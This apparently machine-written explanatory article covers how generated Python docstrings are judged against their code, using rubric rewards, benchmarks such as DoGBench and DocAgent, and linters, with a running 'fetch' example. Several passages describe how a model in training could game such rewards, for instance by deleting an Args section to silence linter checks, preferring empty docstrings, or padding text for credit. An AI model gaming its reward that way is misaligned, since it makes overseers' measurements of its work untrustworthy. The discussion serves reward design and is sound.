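# Judging generated code documentation against the code it describes

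## What is being judged, and how a judgment becomes a reward

A docstring is the description attached to a function, class or module inside the source file. In Python it sits directly beneath the line that names the function, and it usually gives, in order, a one-sentence summary, an entry for each parameter, the return value and the errors the function can raise. Tools such as Javadoc and Sphinx collect a project's docstrings into reference documentation, where programmers look up what a function expects and returns.

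The main readers of code documentation are developers who want to call a function without studying its body. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) cites an estimate that developers spend up to 58% of their time understanding programs. Coding agents, which are language models that search, edit and run code with little supervision, are a newer group of readers. *DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a documentation system from Meta AI, notes that such models depend on accurate docstrings to understand code. Language models also write many docstrings now, and *DocAgent* lists three recurring faults in their output: missing parameter or return descriptions, little context or rationale, and references to components that do not exist.

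### The running example

The function below requests a web address and tries again if the request times out. Its docstring has several things wrong with it.

```python
def fetch(url, retries=3, timeout=10.0):
    """Fetch the URL and return the response.

    Args:
        retries: Number of attempts after the first.
        timeout: Seconds allowed for each attempt.
        backoff: Factor that multiplies the delay.

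    Returns:
        The response, or None if all attempts fail.

    Use only for idempotent requests.
    """
    for attempt in range(retries):
        try:
            return _get(url, timeout=timeout)
        except TimeoutError:
            if attempt == retries - 1:
                raise
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
```

With the default settings, the function calls `_get` at most three times. It waits one second after the first timeout and two seconds after the second, and it raises the third to the caller. Any other error, such as a refused connection, reaches the caller immediately because the code catches only `TimeoutError`.

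The docstring contains six claims, a claim being one statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own.

| Claim | Verdict | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The function fetches the URL and returns the response | True | The `return` line |
| 2. `retries` counts attempts after the first | False | `range(retries)` counts every attempt |
| 3. `timeout` is seconds per attempt | True | The body of `_get` |
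| 4. `backoff` multiplies the delay | False | The signature has no `backoff` |
| 5. The function returns None if all attempts fail | False | The `raise` on the last attempt |
| 6. Callers should use it only for idempotent requests | Open | Nothing in the code |

Claim 2 is an easy mistake, since the parameter's name suggests it. A reader who believes it expects four calls by default, but the code makes three. Judging claim 3 requires reading the body of `_get`, because `fetch` only passes the number on and `_get` applies it as a limit in seconds on a single request. Claim 4 describes a parameter that doesn't exist, so a caller who passes `backoff=2` gets a `TypeError`. The claim is more plausible because the delay does double from one wait to the next.

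Claim 5 would probably do the most damage. A developer or an agent who trusts it checks for `None`, leaves out the handler for `TimeoutError`, and ships a program that crashes when the network is slow. The function does return `None` when `retries=0`, because the loop never runs and execution reaches the end of the function. The claim is still false as an account of failure, since the function made no attempt that could fail. But someone who tried only `retries=0` would see the value the docstring led them to expect.

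Claim 6 is different in kind because the source file isn't enough to check it. A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The warning sounds sensible because a request that timed out may still have reached the server, so a retry could place an order twice. But whether it is right depends on how the servers handle a repeated request and what the maintainers intended the function for, and the file records neither.

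The docstring also leaves things out. The parameter list has no entry for `url`, and no sentence describes the waits between attempts.

### Three separate questions

These faults fall under three questions: whether the text is true to the code (faithfulness), whether it contains what a reader needs (completeness), and whether it contains words that no reader needs (verbosity). Research on code summaries, the short descriptions that usually open a docstring, has long asked human raters roughly these questions. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) hired 30 professional Java programmers and showed each one 210 methods. The programmers marked on a four-point scale whether each summary was accurate, whether it lacked important information, and whether it contained a lot of unnecessary information.

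A summary can be accurate but incomplete. For a Java method named `buildSpatialQueryString`, a small neural network produced "build a query from the given string", while the human-written summary mentioned the plugin syntax that the query used. On a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst, the network's summary scored 1.5 for accuracy and 4 for completeness, while the human one scored 2.5 and 3. The network had mostly rephrased the method's name, which made errors unlikely but gave readers little useful information.

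Deleting claims 2, 4 and 5 would likewise remove every false sentence from the `fetch` docstring, but a caller would then learn nothing about retries or failure. Even an empty docstring contains no false claims. A paragraph narrating the loop line by line would cover the waits and the errors but make them hard to find. A single overall score doesn't show which of these tradeoffs a writer has made.

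Yang and colleagues divide the evaluation a little differently for DocAgent, into completeness, helpfulness and truthfulness. They don't score excess length separately, but a model judging helpfulness considers, among other things, whether the summary is "informative yet brief".

### Why the old measures fail

For most programming tasks, training can use tests. A test calls the function, compares the result with the expected one, and passes or fails. Unless a docstring contains runnable examples, tests can't check it, because it has no effect on how the program behaves. The test suite for `fetch` gives the same result with the docstring above, a corrected one, or none.

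*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers that apply reinforcement learning to software. The reward for generating, translating or repairing code comes mainly from running the result, while the reward for describing code comes from how closely the description resembles one that a person wrote earlier. Systems from 2018 and 2020, for instance, rewarded the model with a BLEU score after it had finished the whole description.

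BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, counts how many of the draft's words and short word sequences (normally up to four words) also occur in the human-written reference. ROUGE, usually reported alongside it, puts more weight on how much of the reference the draft recovers. One common version is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

Suppose the reference for `fetch` reads "Raises TimeoutError if every attempt times out". The false sentence "Returns None if every attempt times out" shares five of its seven words with the reference, while the true sentence "Propagates the final timeout when no call finishes within its limit" shares none. Haque and colleagues point out that word overlap penalises replacing "delete" with "remove" as much as replacing it with "add", even though "remove" preserves the meaning and "add" reverses it.

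Mastropaolo and Di Penta distrust these metrics both because wording can differ and because the references, which researchers typically mine from public repositories, may be poor or out of date. A model that learns to match flawed references also learns their mistakes. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders*, cite an audit of a widely used Java dataset in which 22.8% of the comments were inconsistent with their code. The programmers in the 2022 study also rated the human-written references as less accurate, on average, than the output of that small neural network (3.05 against 2.64, where lower is better), although they found the references more complete.

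Embedding metrics partly solve the first problem. They turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists, so synonyms count as close. In the same study, the best of them, SentenceBERT, correlated at 0.82 with the similarity people perceived between two summaries, compared with 0.72 for BLEU. But embedding metrics still measure similarity to the reference, so they don't help when the reference is wrong.

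There is also direct evidence that overlap does not measure how useful a summary is to readers. Mastropaolo and Di Penta describe an experiment in which Stapleton and colleagues gave 45 students and professional developers comprehension tasks on documented functions. The BLEU and ROUGE scores of the generated summaries did not correlate with the participants' performance. In a larger rating study by Roy and colleagues, with 6,253 evaluations, a gain of less than two points on such metrics did not correspond to a meaningful difference in quality.

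Masud and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards measure textual overlap more directly than correctness. They still recommend similarity as the primary reward for this task because, they argue, success at it means closeness to the reference. This describes the benchmarks fairly, but it is poor advice for anyone who wants the documentation to be correct.

The obvious solution is to let the evaluator see the code. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) proposes giving a language model the code and asking it to rate the summary as a person would, and finds this useful even without a reference text. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of 29 studies, treats scoring by language models as an attempt to capture qualities that traditional metrics do not reflect. A language model that decides whether a text meets a criterion is called a judge.

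### The rubric reward

A judge that returns one overall mark has the same problem as any other single mark. A rubric splits the mark up. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, in natural language, that an evaluator can check independently of one another. Each criterion has a weight.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the checked list into a number:

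$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the draft meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The reward $r$ is the weight of the criteria the draft meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With positive weights, $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and dividing by the total makes the reward for a function with five criteria comparable to the reward for one with twelve. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a more general form in which each criterion can receive a graded score instead of a yes or no.

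Training on tests is the special case with a single criterion, "the tests pass". The formula applies wherever each $c_j$ comes from. Chen and colleagues describe a system that sends each criterion to either a deterministic program or a model judge, depending on the kind of criterion. This matters a good deal for documentation, because a few lines of code can establish that `backoff` is missing from the signature without a model judge.

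Here is a small rubric for `fetch`, with weights chosen only for illustration. Draft A is the docstring above. Draft B drops the `backoff` entry and states correctly that the last timeout reaches the caller, but still has no entry for `url`. Draft C also corrects the timeout statement and adds `url`, but keeps `backoff`.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no parameter that the signature lacks | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
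| Describes correctly what happens when every attempt times out | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes every parameter in the signature | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opens with a one-sentence summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.7** |

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes several drafts for the same function, the evaluators score them, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model to make the word choices in the better drafts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of prompts, and nobody has to show the model a correct docstring. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, had a small commercial model judge them, and updated the model being trained with GRPO, a method that compares each response with the others in its group. The standard objective, as Shan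 and Shao write it, also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments on medical questions, a model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating scored 23.9% on held-out questions, and one trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. The result may not carry over to docstrings, because the subject was medicine. The better model was also trained without the weighted sum, using a judge that saw the whole rubric and returned one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found this variant the strongest overall and the weighted sum easier to interpret. For documentation, the weighted sum has another advantage. It scores each criterion separately, so a program can score the ones it is able to check.

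The weighted sum also does not measure anything the rubric leaves out. None of the five criteria above covers the meaning of `retries`, so a fourth draft that combined the corrections in B and C would earn the full 1.0 and could still lead readers to expect four calls where the code makes three. Training would then push the model towards writing more docstrings like it.

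## Writing the criteria

The usefulness of a rubric reward depends on where its criteria come from. Researchers have taken them from published standards for technical writing, from a project's existing documentation, and from studying a particular piece of code. Studying the code takes the most work, but it is the only approach that ties the criteria to what the code does.

### What makes a criterion checkable

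Suppose a rubric for `fetch` contains the criterion "explains retries well". Two careful judges could disagree about the same docstring and neither would be wrong, because nobody has specified what a good explanation contains. A hurried judge might also accept "Number of attempts after the first", which reads well and is false. Four narrower criteria can replace it:

- The docstring states that `retries` is the total number of attempts, including the first.
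- It states that only a timeout leads to another attempt.
- It states that the function waits between attempts and that the wait doubles each time.
- It states that the last timeout reaches the caller as a `TimeoutError`.

Each of these criteria states the fact it tests. To apply the first one, a judge compares the draft's wording with the criterion and doesn't have to work out what `range(retries)` does. "Total number of calls" passes, "Number of attempts after the first" fails, and "Number of retries" fails because it doesn't make clear whether the first call counts. The person writing the criterion reads the loop once for all the drafts, so a misreading affects how every draft is judged.

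In *DOGBENCH*, a benchmark for user-facing software documentation, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) also aim each criterion at one observable review decision. One of their examples is a change to Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters, that would let one settings file hold several YAML documents. They reject "explains multi-document values well" as untestable and instead use separate criteria to check whether the text says that Helm processes the documents in order, that later values override earlier ones, and that nested maps merge recursively.

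Some evidence suggests that narrow criteria produce consistent verdicts, though it comes from judging code changes. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a judge apply each of 100 criteria five times to the same patch (a proposed set of edits). The verdicts varied on 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by a weaker model, Qwen3-32B. They attribute this consistency to their instruction that criteria be atomic (one property each) and self-contained. That is plausible, but the experiment varied the model writing the criteria, not the instruction.

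A criterion can also be too narrow. "Uses the term exponential backoff" would fail a docstring that says "waits one second, then two", which is just as correct and arguably clearer. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) instruct the model writing their criteria to make sure any correct solution can satisfy them. Even so, code changes that the projects had accepted averaged 0.814 out of 1 on their own rubrics, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. The scores alone can't show whether the criterion, the change or the judge was at fault. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model classify the criteria failed by patches that passed every test but scored low on the rubric. It classed 46% of these criteria as low-utility, a category that includes over-specified and redundant criteria.

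### Criteria from general standards

The easiest approach is to write one list of criteria and use it for every function. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, do this for CodeDoc, a system that describes Python functions and classes. A small model, GPT-5-mini, extracted candidate criteria from ISO/IEC/IEEE 26514, an international standard on information for software users, and from GitHub's documentation style guide. The researchers then removed duplicates by hand, leaving 14 criteria from the ISO standard and 12 from GitHub. A judge scores each from 1 ("Not Mention") to 5 ("Excellent").

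Many of the 26 dimensions make little sense for a docstring. They cover font size and colour contrast, tables of contents, copyright notices, spare room for longer translations, and titles of 60 to 80 characters. A few do apply, such as avoiding repetition and listing requirements before a sensitive task.

The more serious problem is that no dimension covers whether statements about the code are true. The judge's prompt contains the document and the dimension's definition, but not the source code. One GitHub dimension covers helping users to "recognize and understand issues". The false claim that `fetch` returns `None` on failure could score as well on it as the correct claim that it raises `TimeoutError`, since both are clear and the judge can't tell which is true.

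The validation doesn't close this gap. Han and colleagues masked 20%, 40% or 60% of each file in the official PyTorch documentation and found that scores fell steadily as they masked more. This shows that the scores are sensitive to missing text, but the test inserted no false sentences. Three graduate students also rated 45 pairs of documents, and their average scores correlated at 0.72 with the judge's. However, the students used eight of the same ISO dimensions as the judge, so an inaccurate document could score well with both.

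CodeDoc also puts the criteria into the prompt of the model that writes the documentation. Han and colleagues argue that any resulting inflation affects all the systems equally because all are judged by the same rubric. This isn't convincing, because only CodeDoc's writing model was given the rubric. Under the ISO criteria, with all dimensions judged in one conversation, CodeDoc scored 3.72 against 3.18 for RepoAgent, an earlier documentation system. When the researchers removed the criteria from the writing prompt, CodeDoc's average fell by 0.40, which is most of that lead. Some of the 0.40 may be real improvement, but scoring with the same rubric can't show how much came from writing to fit it.

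### Criteria from existing documentation

A project's official documentation contains facts that no general standard could supply. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) uses this documentation to evaluate systems that document whole repositories. It parses the documentation into a tree, has models from several families each write a rubric that follows the tree, and merges the rubrics. For RAGFlow, a document-search project, the broad heading "Document Processing Engine" contains the more specific item "DeepDoc Visual Parser for complex layouts". Three judge models decide only whether the generated text adequately covers each item at the bottom of the tree. The score for each broader item is a weighted average of the scores for the items directly below it.

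Hoang and colleagues report 73.65% semantic and 70.84% structural reliability for these rubrics. The semantic figure comes from comparing rubrics that different models generated for the same project. For each criterion in one rubric, a program uses embeddings to find the closest match in the other, then averages the similarities in both directions. The structural figure compares the depth of the two trees, the number of items in them and the spread of their weights. Both figures measure agreement between models, so they can be high even when the criteria are wrong. If the manual wrongly lists `None` as the return value of `fetch`, several models can generate the same criterion from it, and that criterion would penalise every correct docstring for `fetch`.

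The audit of Java comments showed that this worry is reasonable. Liu and colleagues also found serious errors in documentation that maintainers had reviewed and merged. A page for dlt, a data-loading library, contained an instruction to call `optimize.compact()` on a table object that has no such operation. A rubric built from that page could reward a model for repeating the mistake.

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that humans have not comprehensively verified their rubrics. In a pilot study, three participants preferred CodeWiki's documentation to that of DeepWiki, a commercial system, in seven of nine comparisons, but the participants also judged correctness relative to the official documentation. CodeWiki's benchmark score of 68.79%, against 64.06% for DeepWiki, is therefore best read as a measure of how much it covers the topics the maintainers chose to write about.

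### Criteria from exploring the repository

The remaining option is to study the code before writing the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues give an agent a bug description and a copy of the repository, and let it search and read files before it writes weighted pass-or-fail criteria. For one task, a model without access to the code wrote that the patch should modify the "file that contains HTML generation logic". With access, it named the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`. The researchers used the rubrics to pick the best of 16 patches for each bug. When they removed the agent's access to the repository, the share of bugs fixed fell by 4.0 percentage points for one patch-writing model and 1.4 for another.

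Both studies of code changes report a cost of about 25 cents per rubric. Gerek and colleagues report another half a cent for each patch judged. At those prices, a rubric and verdicts on 16 drafts would cost roughly 33 cents. That seems affordable for training, although documentation might need a longer investigation.

Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks and found that scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments of the same patch with a fixed rubric (a standard deviation of 0.081 against 0.020). Training methods that compare drafts of the same function can use one rubric for the whole group to keep the comparison fair, but the model still learns from whichever criteria that rubric happened to include.

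### How DoGBench builds a rubric

DoGBench applies this kind of research to documentation, mostly guides and reference pages rather than docstrings. It has 292 items from open source projects. Each item gives an agent a repository as it stood before some change, plus a trigger, which is either a code change or a reported gap in the documentation. The agent should edit the documentation in 205 items and leave it alone in the other 87. The rubrics for the 205 items that call for edits contain 3,273 criteria, about 16 each.

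Liu and colleagues tried two other methods first. In one, they generated questions from the original change and checked whether an agent could answer them from the new documentation. The questions were often too broad, or were about technical details that had little to do with readers' goals. In the other, they turned the documentation into executable tests. This worked well for step-by-step procedures, but a test could fail because of an old page, a broken environment or an assumption made by the test generator, so they found it hard to tell whether the edit under review had caused the failure.

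The rubric method they settled on has several steps:

1. **Research.** An agent with internet and shell access studies the change and the repository. It can install the software and run examples. It may come across the documentation that humans eventually merged, but it must find independent evidence for every criterion.
2. **Synthesis.** A model turns the findings into criteria with explicit conditions for passing and failing.
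3. **Differential review.** The rubric agent compares anonymous candidate edits side by side, looking for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. A difference only raises a question, which the agent then takes back to the evidence. It also records supported needs that none of the candidates meets.
4. **Audit and debate.** A model from another family challenges the criteria and their priorities. The two models exchange evidence until the auditor accepts the rubric or they reach a set limit. The longest saved debate that the researchers inspected ran to 28 messages after the opening audit.

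One debate concerned Doc Detective, a tool whose `--input` option had begun to accept several paths separated by commas. The code confirmed that the option left web addresses unchanged, so the two models disagreed only about how important it was for the documentation to mention this. The rubric's author pointed out that most candidate edits mentioned it. The auditor replied that the issue, the code change and its tests all focused on local files, and the author agreed to lower the priority.

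Even this process doesn't always yield atomic criteria. For Jujutsu, a version control system, one criterion covered the return types of three functions. An agent corrected two of them, missed the third, and got no credit. Liu and colleagues also found overlapping criteria and tried merging them, but kept them separate because merging sometimes lost important distinctions.

### Rewarding statements and penalising errors

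DoGBench has three types of criterion. A **requirement** always applies, and the draft passes or fails it. A **conditional criterion** is also pass or fail, but applies only if the draft does something particular, such as including an example. A **deduction-only guardrail** names something the draft must not contain, such as an invented command. The draft loses a point for including it but gains nothing for leaving it out.

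The small rubric for `fetch` in the previous section shows why the last rule is needed. It gave three points out of ten for naming no parameters absent from the signature and one for repeating nothing. An empty docstring earns all four points, for a reward of 0.4, while the flawed but partly useful original earned 0.2. A model trained on that rubric would learn to prefer an empty docstring to a decent first attempt.

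Gerek and colleagues found a similar weakness in real scores. One group of their criteria covers harm that a patch should avoid, such as weakening tests or needlessly changing dependencies. A patch can avoid all those harms and still not fix the bug. For each group, they calculated how often a successful patch outscored a failed one, where chance gives 0.5. The figure was 0.583 for the harm criteria and between 0.76 and 0.77 for the other three groups.

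Priorities are separate from types. They run from P0 to P3, and P0 is for defects that would block the edit on their own, such as misstating important behaviour, inventing an interface or omitting something the reader needs for the main task. There are 798 P0 criteria. Let $R$ be the number of requirements and triggered conditional criteria, $P$ the number of those that pass, and $G$ the number of broken guardrails. The score before any cap is

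$$\tilde{q} = 100 \times \frac{\max(0,\; P - G)}{R}$$

If any P0 criterion fails, the reported score is $\min(\tilde{q}, 60)$. Otherwise it is $\tilde{q}$.

The table applies the formula to three docstrings for `fetch`, with priorities chosen for illustration. A is the original. D corrects every error and fills every gap except the waits between attempts. E also includes the waits but keeps the entry for `backoff`.

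| Criterion | Type | Priority | A | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a one-sentence summary | Requirement | P2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Describes `url` | Requirement | P1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| States that `retries` counts every attempt | Requirement | P0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| States that `timeout` is in seconds, per attempt | Requirement | P1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| States that the last timeout reaches the caller | Requirement | P0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
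| States that only timeouts lead to another attempt | Requirement | P1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| States that the function waits, and that the wait doubles | Requirement | P1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Any example call matches the signature | Conditional | P1 | – | – | – |
| Names a parameter that the signature lacks | Guardrail | P0 | Broken | – | Broken |
| **Score before the cap** | | | **14.3** | **85.7** | **85.7** |
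| **Reported score** | | | **14.3** | **85.7** | **60** |

None of the drafts contains an example, so $R$ is 7. D passes six requirements and breaks no guardrail, while E passes all seven and loses one point for `backoff`. Both score 6/7, or 85.7. The cap then separates them, because a missing detail about waiting is less harmful than a parameter that causes a `TypeError`.

The cap doesn't guarantee that a draft without critical errors wins. One that met only the two P0 requirements would score 28.6, less than half of E's 60. Liu and colleagues describe 60 as a policy choice and didn't derive it from editing time or acceptance decisions.

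Guardrails also catch errors that requirements miss. One agent wrote that Helm 4 uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. That is the default for new installations, but releases created with Helm 3 keep the older method unless the user switches. The agent explained this correctly further down, so its text could pass a requirement to state the difference even though the opening misstates the default. Requirements also encourage a model in training to say more, since each extra fact can earn credit.

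Guardrails are difficult to write because someone has to foresee the error. Only someone who had seen a draft with an invented `backoff` parameter would think to write "Does not mention `backoff`". The general version, "names no parameter that the signature lacks", covers the same error without anyone having to foresee it.

### Agreement with maintainers

Liu and colleagues compared their generated rubrics with criteria from the projects' maintainers, who reviewed 42 items without seeing the generated rubrics. The maintainers commented on anonymous candidate edits, a model drafted criteria from the comments, and each maintainer then edited and approved the result. This took about 30 minutes to an hour per rubric, so the researchers didn't do it for every item.

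The generated rubrics recovered most of what the maintainers wanted. Average recall, weighted by priority, was 0.892 on the 21 items with completed comparisons. The maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8% of the generated criteria, but the rest weren't necessarily wrong. Of the 137 criteria with no counterpart, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, including safeguards against invented content.

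In a separate check of 330 verdicts, the scoring model agreed with a human reference 93.9% of the time. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agreement wasn't blinded: one of the paper's authors reviewed and settled disagreements in the reference.

The maintainers also disagreed about the less critical criteria. Some put more weight on style, and some preferred broad coverage where others wanted a short path through the task. Liu and colleagues concluded that no single weighting would suit all of them, so every criterion counts equally apart from the P0 cap. These disagreements were about what good documentation looks like, so reading more of the code wouldn't have resolved them.

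### What the agents got wrong

The researchers tested seven combinations of model and coding tool on 117 items whose rubrics remain private. The main score is the harmonic mean of the average quality of the edits and the share of items needing no edit that the agent left alone. Qwen3.8 Max with OpenCode came first with 47.3 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex on 46.2. GPT-5.6 Sol produced better edits on average (44.1 against 34.1) but left the documentation alone in only 48.6% of the cases where it should have, compared with 77.1% for Qwen. GPT-5.5 did worst on this measure, at 28.6%, and finished last overall.

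An unnecessary edit makes work for maintainers, who must review it, and for readers, who must get past it. But the labels for these items are less reliable than the others. Some are based only on nobody having made a related documentation change within 90 days, and a maintainer may have forgotten to make one. Each agent also attempted each item only once, so the 1.1-point gap at the top is weak evidence of which agent is better.

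An audit of 1,267 submitted edits is more useful for anyone designing a reward. One edit can have several faults:

| Fault | Share of edits | Comparable fault in the `fetch` docstring |
|---|---|---|
| Gap that stops the reader completing the task | 45.5% | No statement that callers must handle `TimeoutError` |
| Technical inaccuracy about something real | 36.6% | `retries` described as attempts after the first |
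| Fabricated content | 6.1% | The `backoff` parameter |

Invented names are the easiest errors to detect automatically, but here they were the least common of the three. The inaccuracies mostly concerned real features, and agents presented behaviour that holds only under narrow conditions as general. In 33.1% of cases, the agent stopped before reading the decisive code, schema or test and made a plausible assumption instead. A reward that checked only names would miss most of these errors. The proportions may differ for docstrings, where the writer can usually see the whole function. Liu and colleagues also admit that the line between fabrication and inaccuracy is not always clear.

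Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with Promptless, a company that sells documentation agents and could benefit from evidence that general-purpose agents do badly. The paper discloses this, and the public items include their rubrics, so outsiders can check the grading standard.

The scores probably miss padding too. When the researchers asked a judge in general terms to flag fluent prose that conveyed little, it flagged 3.2% of the edits. It flagged 7.6% when they listed specific patterns, such as redundant paraphrase and excessive bullet points. DoGBench also has no deterministic checks for code samples or links. A model judge even decided whether the Jujutsu page listed the right return types, though a short program could have checked this by comparing strings.

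## Checking names, parameters and structure by parsing the code

The `backoff` entry in the `fetch` docstring is false because `backoff` isn't one of the three parameters in the function's signature. A static check can find this kind of error without any judgment by parsing the code, without running it, and comparing the docstring with the signature. The check takes almost no compute per draft and gives the same result every time, so it suits training, where a model writes thousands of drafts.

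### Comparing two sets of names

A parser turns source text into a syntax tree, a nested structure with a node for each function, argument and statement. The tree for `fetch` contains three parameters, two default values (3 and 10.0), one `return` statement and one `raise` statement. It contains no types because the code has no type annotations. The `raise` statement doesn't name an exception, so a program has to check the surrounding `except` clause to determine that `raise` passes on a `TimeoutError`.

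The tree also holds the docstring, as plain text. Each entry under `Args:` starts with a name and a colon, so a simple pattern can extract the names. If `source` holds the text of `fetch`, the whole comparison takes a few lines of Python:

```python
import ast, re

func = ast.parse(source).body[0]
signature = {a.arg for a in func.args.args}

entries = ast.get_docstring(func).split("Args:")[1].split("Returns:")[0]
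documented = set(re.findall(r"^\s+(\w+):", entries, re.M))

documented - signature   # {'backoff'}
signature - documented   # {'url'}
```

A real tool has to handle more cases than this. For example, a description that continued on a new line beginning "Note:" would add a parameter called `Note`.

Two fractions summarise the result. Let $S$ be the set of parameters in the signature and $D$ the set that the docstring documents:

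$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap S|}{|D|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Precision is the share of documented parameters that exist, and recall is the share of existing parameters that the docstring documents. For `fetch`, the docstring and the function signature share `retries` and `timeout`, so precision and recall are both 2/3. The docstring lowers precision by including `backoff`, which is not a parameter, and lowers recall by omitting `url`.

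It is better to report precision and recall separately than to combine them. In the first rubric example, draft B dropped the invented parameter `backoff` but still lacked `url`, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Draft C added `url` but kept `backoff`, which gives a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1. The usual combination, the F1 score, is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. B scores 0.80 and C scores 0.86, even though the invented parameter in C does more harm than the missing entry in B, since most callers can guess what `url` means.

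An empty docstring has a recall of 0, but its precision is 0/0, so whoever writes the reward has to choose a value for it. Setting it to 1 would again reward an empty docstring.

### What existing linters check

Programmers have for years run checks like these with linters, programs that report likely mistakes in source files without running them. pydoclint, a linter for Python docstrings, compares a function's documented parameters with its signature by name, order and type. It also compares the docstring's sections on return values, yielded values and exceptions with the return, yield and raise statements in the body, and a class's documented attributes with its actual ones.

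The `fetch` docstring has three entries for three parameters, so pydoclint's rules about too few or too many arguments don't apply as worded, but its rule about differing names does. Another rule covers functions that have a `raise` statement but no "Raises" section in the docstring. A report from that rule would direct a maintainer to the part of `fetch` that claim 5 gets wrong, although the rule doesn't check claim 5 itself.

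Ruff, a general Python linter made by Astral, has separate rules for the two parameter faults. The rule in Astral's *docstring-extraneous-parameter (DOC102)* would report `backoff`, but it is still in preview, so users have to turn it on. The rule in Astral's *undocumented-param (D417)* covers the missing `url`. It applies when a project uses Google's docstring convention, and it checks only docstrings that already have an arguments section.

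Deleting the whole `Args:` section from `fetch` would therefore stop both rules from reporting anything. This might not matter to a maintainer, because people rarely delete documentation to avoid linter warnings. But a model in training could learn to do so if each report lowered its reward. The reward function should compute recall from the signature even when the docstring has no `Args:` section.

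Other rules can reject accurate docstrings. According to pydoclint's *notes for users*, types in the docstring must match the signature word for word, so the linter reports "int, optional" for a parameter annotated `Optional[int]`, although the phrase is correct and common. Its developers consider this a reasonable trade-off for speed and less ambiguity. By default, pydoclint also expects docstrings to leave out default values. An option instead requires them in the form `default=3` and checks them against the signature.

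numpydoc's *Validation* lists 37 checks for the docstring layout that the NumPy library uses. Three of them compare parameters with the signature, looking for missing names, unknown names and wrong order. Many of the others concern style, such as whether the summary ends with a full stop or begins with "Generate" instead of "Generates". According to the page, most projects won't want every warning. A reward that counted warnings would penalize a missing full stop as much as an invented parameter.

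Java has had a similar tool, DocLint, since version 8. OpenJDK's *JEP 172* (2012), which proposed it, explains that developers had traced errors in Java's published specifications to mistakes in source comments. DocLint reports `@param` entries for parameters that don't exist, parameters without an entry, and `@see` links to types that don't exist. It also checks for broken HTML and accessibility problems.

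The manual for Java 25, in the copy hosted by Arch Linux, distinguishes levels of severity. A missing comment may warrant only a warning, while a link to an unknown declaration warrants an error. These levels are also a sensible starting point for weights in a rubric. The manual doesn't claim that the checks are complete, and Oracle's *JavaDoc Tool* strongly recommends that authors proofread the generated pages.

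### DocAgent's two static checks

Linters check a docstring's fixed sections but mostly skip names in ordinary sentences. Yang and colleagues checked both when they evaluated DocAgent, and also used a model judge to assess the qualities that parsing can't measure.

To score completeness, a program reads the signature and body of each function or class and decides which sections its docstring needs. A function without parameters doesn't need an "Args" section, for example. The score is the share of required sections that the docstring has. If `fetch` needs a summary, "Args", "Returns" and "Raises", the original docstring scores 0.75 because it lacks "Raises". Adding that section would bring the score to 1 even if its content were false, and correcting the docstring's existing false entries wouldn't change the score.

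To check truthfulness, a language model lists the classes, functions, methods and attributes from the repository that the docstring mentions. It is instructed to skip Python keywords, built-in types and common external libraries. A program then looks up each name in a graph of the repository's components, built by parsing every file. The existence ratio is the number of distinct names found divided by the number listed.

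GPT-4o rated the helpfulness of the summary, the longer description and the parameter descriptions separately, each from 1 to 5. Its prompts contained a rubric for each part and examples of good and bad text.

The test set had 366 components (120 functions, 178 methods and 68 classes) from nine Python repositories. Yang and colleagues chose these nine to reflect the range of size and complexity among 164 popular repositories created after the start of 2025. They compared DocAgent with two chat models that received only the code snippet, and with CodeLlama-13B used as a code-completion tool.

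| System | Completeness | Helpfulness | Names extracted | Existence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocAgent with GPT-4o mini | 0.934 | 3.88 | 305 | 95.74% |
| DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B | 0.953 | 2.35 | 600 | 88.17% |
| Chat, GPT-4o mini | 0.815 | 2.95 | 347 | 61.10% |
| Chat, CodeLlama-34B | 0.724 | 2.16 | 488 | 68.03% |
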